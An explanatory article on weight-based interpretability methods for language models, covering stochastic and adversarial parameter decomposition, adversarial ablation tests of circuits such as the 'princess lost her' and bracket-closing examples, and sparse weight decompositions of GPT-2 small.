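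Each piece has rank one, like the pieces in singular value decomposition. If piece k reads the direction vₖ and writes along uₖ, the whole matrix turns an input x into

output = Σ (vₖ · x) uₖ

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces with perpendicular directions, so a 768 by 768 matrix has at most 768 pieces. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces, and their directions can overlap, so it might separate mechanisms that the model stores in superposition. It also chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's predictions, which singular value decomposition ignores.

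### Doubts about features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders find features by looking for patterns in activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that such methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of features the model uses. For example, if a network processes colour and shape separately but red squares are common in the data, an autoencoder may still learn a feature for red squares, because that feature allows a shorter description of the activations. One of the two researchers accepts in the comments on the post that this is "not a knockdown argument".

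Transcoders also replace part of the network with a different kind of function, which may compute its output in steps the original doesn't use. Switching off any of the weight pieces still leaves a network with the original architecture.

Even so, a decomposition of the weights can be completely misleading. The online version of the 2026 paper gives an extreme example in which every text in the training data has its own component. Each component counts as important only on its own text, where it reproduces the model's output without the others. The components therefore form a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works.

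This decomposition fails if some unimportant components are also on, because they interfere with the right component. Parameter decomposition therefore requires the output to stay the same no matter which unimportant components are on, off or partly on. An explanation that meets this requirement is more likely to be mechanistically faithful, meaning that it describes the steps the model takes.

### Two earlier versions

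*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with the first version of this method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each APD component was as large as the whole model, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components would be active on each input. APD also used gradient attribution, which can be inaccurate, to determine which components mattered.

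Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one pieces, which take much less memory than APD's. A small trained network predicts each piece's importance, g, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from off to fully on. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that were too difficult for APD.

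*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers. In a two-layer model trained to continue repeated sequences, the method found the expected two steps of an induction head. Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active pieces, and suppressing one or two in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to predict the right sport. But with so little text, training can add new calculations to pieces that aren't needed for either sentence. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time.

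Random tests can also miss serious errors. Suppose 100 pieces thought to be unimportant affect the score of an answer, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. When all 100 are on, the effects cancel. If each is set to a random strength between 0 and 1, the total typically differs from zero by only about 0.3. But if the 50 positive pieces are on and the 50 negative ones are off, the total is 5. Random tests would almost never find this combination.

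### Searching for the worst combination

The 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds a search for such combinations. In this search, called adversarial ablation, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the unimportant pieces to change the model's predictions as much as possible. Training then changes the pieces and their predicted importance to limit that change. It minimises five terms together.

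| Term | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under the worst combination found |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when unimportant pieces have random strengths |
| Importance | Treating many pieces as important on the same token |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces |

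The frequency term discourages using one piece for two unrelated jobs. It multiplies the number of tokens on which a piece matters by roughly the logarithm of that number. With base 2 logarithms, the penalty is about 9,970 for one piece that matters on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two pieces that matter on 500 each.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They gave its 24 attention and MLP matrices 38,912 possible pieces, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, matter for a given token.

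These few nodes still form many paths. If each layer's active pieces were spread evenly over its six matrices, they would form about 7 × 10¹⁵ paths within one token's stream, counting query, key and value inputs separately. The same model has about 10¹⁹ paths when the nodes are whole heads and single neurons.

The network that predicts which pieces matter is also complicated. Judging by its published dimensions, this eight-layer transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. It can also use later tokens in the text, which the original model can't.

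### How much the pieces preserve

The table shows the prediction error with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same error.

| Pieces on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
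| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 21 percent. The model still writes similar text, but it loses abilities that took most of its training to learn.

Adversarial ablation moves the predictions much further from the original model's. The next table shows this difference as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions.

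| Steps taken by the optimiser | Divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing, with the same probability for all 50,277 tokens, would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps or more, the optimiser can therefore make the model much worse than guessing by changing only pieces that VPD classifies as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust.

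When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, use more features when allowed more. But when they repeated the training from different random starting points, the pieces themselves changed considerably. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for both their read and write directions, compared with 0.8 for the features of ordinary per-layer transcoders. The number of pieces may therefore reflect something about the model even though the particular pieces don't. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

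The pieces also cast doubt on treating attention heads as separate nodes. Most query and key pieces in the second layer have weights in every head. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "there is", mainly through two of the six heads.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 percent. To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that still made "her" likely. The model uses an average of 205 pieces per token, so it would use about 600 for these three words.

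They first used ordinary pruning, which tests a circuit with everything else switched off, and found six pieces that form two paths. One path starts at "princess" and uses the value and output matrices of the last attention layer to carry the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". The other starts at "lost" and runs through the third MLP layer, which detects a verb and raises the scores of pronouns.

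They then repeated the search with random and adversarial ablation of the remaining pieces, and it returned 150 pieces. The table shows the probability of "her" with each circuit.

| Pieces outside the circuit | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All off | 89.5% | 100% |
| Random strengths | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial ablation | Below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six pieces score very well on the usual test and even work for "The lady lost her crown". But they make "her" far more likely than the full model does, and adversarial ablation reduces its probability to almost zero. Using random strengths in the search returned 14 pieces but didn't solve the problem, since adversarial ablation still left the probability of "her" below 0.05 percent.

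The larger circuit is still incomplete, since adversarial ablation with an optimiser that takes only four steps lowers the probability to 44.3 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest paths, which closely match the six-piece circuit, but didn't try to explain all 150 pieces.

Those paths do matter in the full model. Removing the last piece on the "princess" path changed the model's top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost his crown", ordinary pruning again found six pieces. Running the "princess" sentence with only those six pieces also produced "his", which suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman. The small circuits therefore include real steps but leave out most of what determines the final probability.

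The comparison of 6 pieces with 150 probably exaggerates the effect of adversarial ablation. The penalty for keeping a piece was 1.0 in the ordinary search and 0.09 in the adversarial one, so the ordinary search favored small circuits much more strongly. The six pieces still failed the adversarial test, but an ordinary search with a weaker penalty might have kept more.

### Parts that cancel each other

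Cancellation can explain why a small circuit passes the ordinary test. Suppose "her" and "his" are the only possible answers, and the circuit scores "her" 2 higher than "his". Outside the circuit, piece A lowers this lead by 3 and piece B raises it by 3, so together they leave it at 2.

| A | B | Lead of "her" | Probability of "her" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | On | 2 | 88% |
| Off | Off | 2 | 88% |
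| On | Off | −1 | 27% |
| Off | On | 5 | 99% |

Ordinary pruning can drop both A and B, because switching them off together changes nothing. Adversarial ablation finds the case in the third row. An explanation that has to preserve the model's exact predictions must include both A and B. One that only has to keep "her" likely must still include B, because B counteracts A.

In the princess example, the search rewarded a high probability for "her" without requiring it to match the model's 58.6 percent. The search could therefore keep pieces like B and leave out pieces like A, even in the 150-piece circuit. This may be why this circuit gives "her" a probability of 100 percent when all the other pieces are switched off.

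Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most methods choose nodes without an adversarial search. The neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and the edges found by training masks could both leave out parts that cancel. The Anthropic fellow's tests of sparse models, described earlier, support this concern because pruning created a behaviour that the full model didn't have.

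It is still unknown how common the problem is. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a few prompts in one small model, using their own pieces as nodes. Many earlier studies replaced activations with average values or values from another prompt, which leaves more of the model's normal activity in place. Some also checked their circuits by removing them from the full model. Testing those circuits with adversarial ablation would show how many have the same fault.

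Adversarial ablation doesn't detect every omission either. It is good at finding parts that cancel, but it can miss parts that duplicate one another. In the earlier example of two nodes, A and B, that each copy the input, either one is enough for the right output. If an explanation includes only A, A stays on throughout the test, so switching B on or off changes nothing. The explanation passes even though the model also uses B.

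### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also studied the text "< u , v", which the model continues with the closing bracket ">" with 54.7 percent probability. Ordinary pruning kept 14 pieces and adversarial pruning kept 158. The two methods' penalties for keeping a piece differed only by a factor of two this time, so they are less likely to explain the gap. The 14 pieces again failed completely under adversarial ablation.

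For a more direct check, the researchers removed the 158-piece circuit's output pieces in the second attention layer from the original model, and the probability of ">" fell to 1.5 percent. Removing the same pieces from the circuit lowered the probability to 2.1 percent under adversarial ablation, but left it at about 100 percent when everything outside the circuit was simply switched off, as in the ordinary test. The ordinary test would therefore have wrongly suggested that these pieces were unnecessary.

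The second and third attention layers work partly in sequence. The second carries information about the open bracket to the position of "v". This helps produce a query in the third layer that matches an opening bracket or a similar symbol, and the third layer then retrieves more information about the symbol's type. Without the third layer's output pieces, the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket, but the probability of ">" falls to 2 percent and that of ")" rises from 8 to 28 percent.

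The diagram of these connections is only a partial explanation. It shows how strongly one piece influences another on this prompt, but calculating the output would require a description of how the pieces combine in the MLP neurons and attention patterns, both of which are nonlinear. In a preliminary test of the MLP layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pairs of pieces overlap little at the neurons, while a few pieces overlap with almost all the others.

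The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing one piece. Several pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Changing the output of one of them made the model much more likely to continue with "o", for a surprised face. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this task because its pieces were unusually specialised, so the edit shows that a piece can be useful but not that most pieces are as easy to control.

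### How strict the test should be

Adversarial ablation can reject good explanations if the search has no limits. The 100 small effects in the earlier example could be interference from mechanisms the model isn't using on this input, which is harmless as long as the effects roughly cancel. An unlimited optimiser could keep the 50 positive ones and switch off the 50 negative ones, and all 100 pieces would then seem important. In a model with a lot of superposition, an explanation might have to include nearly every piece to pass such a test.

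Bushnaq and colleagues limit the optimiser in two ways. When they evaluate a whole decomposition, the optimiser has to use the same strengths for all 128 texts in a batch. This makes it hard to exploit interference that differs from text to text, but the optimiser can still exploit a consistent flaw in the decomposition. The very high divergences after 160 steps occurred under this limit, so interference on individual texts probably doesn't fully explain them. When they study one prompt, the optimiser can adjust only the pieces that VPD marked as important somewhere on that prompt, and the rest get random strengths.

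The test may also be too strict because it treats every piece separately. If A and B in the table above belong to one mechanism, an explanation doesn't need to work with half of that mechanism missing. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces that are often important together, but they apply it only after training, so the optimiser can still split a group.

They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for changes that someone might want to make. For example, a researcher might remove the pieces that matter only in texts about biology and expect the model to work normally on everything else. A decomposition that allowed this could be useful even if an optimiser could find a strange combination that breaks it. But this standard depends on the purpose, so the same circuit could be good enough for editing a model and too incomplete to rule out a hidden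 behaviour.

### Pieces with few connections

VPD limits how many pieces matter on each token, but a piece can read from and write to every coordinate. The sparse weight decomposition from the previous section, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, also uses rank-one pieces but instead limits how many coordinates each piece can read from and write to.

For example, the second MLP matrix in one layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million weights. An ordinary rank-one piece of this matrix has 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 connections. If 768 sparse units together contain half as many nonzero numbers as the matrix has weights, they have an average of 1,536 connections each. That is less than half of 3,840, but still far too many for a person to follow.

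The method chooses the nonzero numbers so that the units reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. It needed less than 1 percent as much text as transcoders or VPD needed to reach the same accuracy. The original form of VPD was never accurate enough to compare circuits fairly, so Yan and colleagues used a version trained to reproduce the outputs of the single matrix. This version's circuits needed more connections than circuits made of sparse units.

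To test whether sparsity caused the advantage, they also split the matrix exactly, using singular value decomposition and random perpendicular directions. The resulting units have almost no zeros, and their circuits needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour. This supports using sparse units, although a measure that counts nonzero numbers naturally favours them.

Yan and colleagues had to retrain their full replacement of GPT-2 small, which reduced its loss from 3.90 to 3.44. That is about the same loss as a model with the same number of nonzero weights that was trained to be sparse from the start. The whole procedure used 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from the start. But the retraining changed what the matrices compute, so the final circuits may partly be those of the retrained model rather than the original.

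Yan and colleagues tested their circuits mainly by setting the excluded units to their average values, and repeated some tests with zeros. Both methods set all the excluded units to fixed values at once, so they could miss units that cancel one another, as ordinary pruning did in the princess example.
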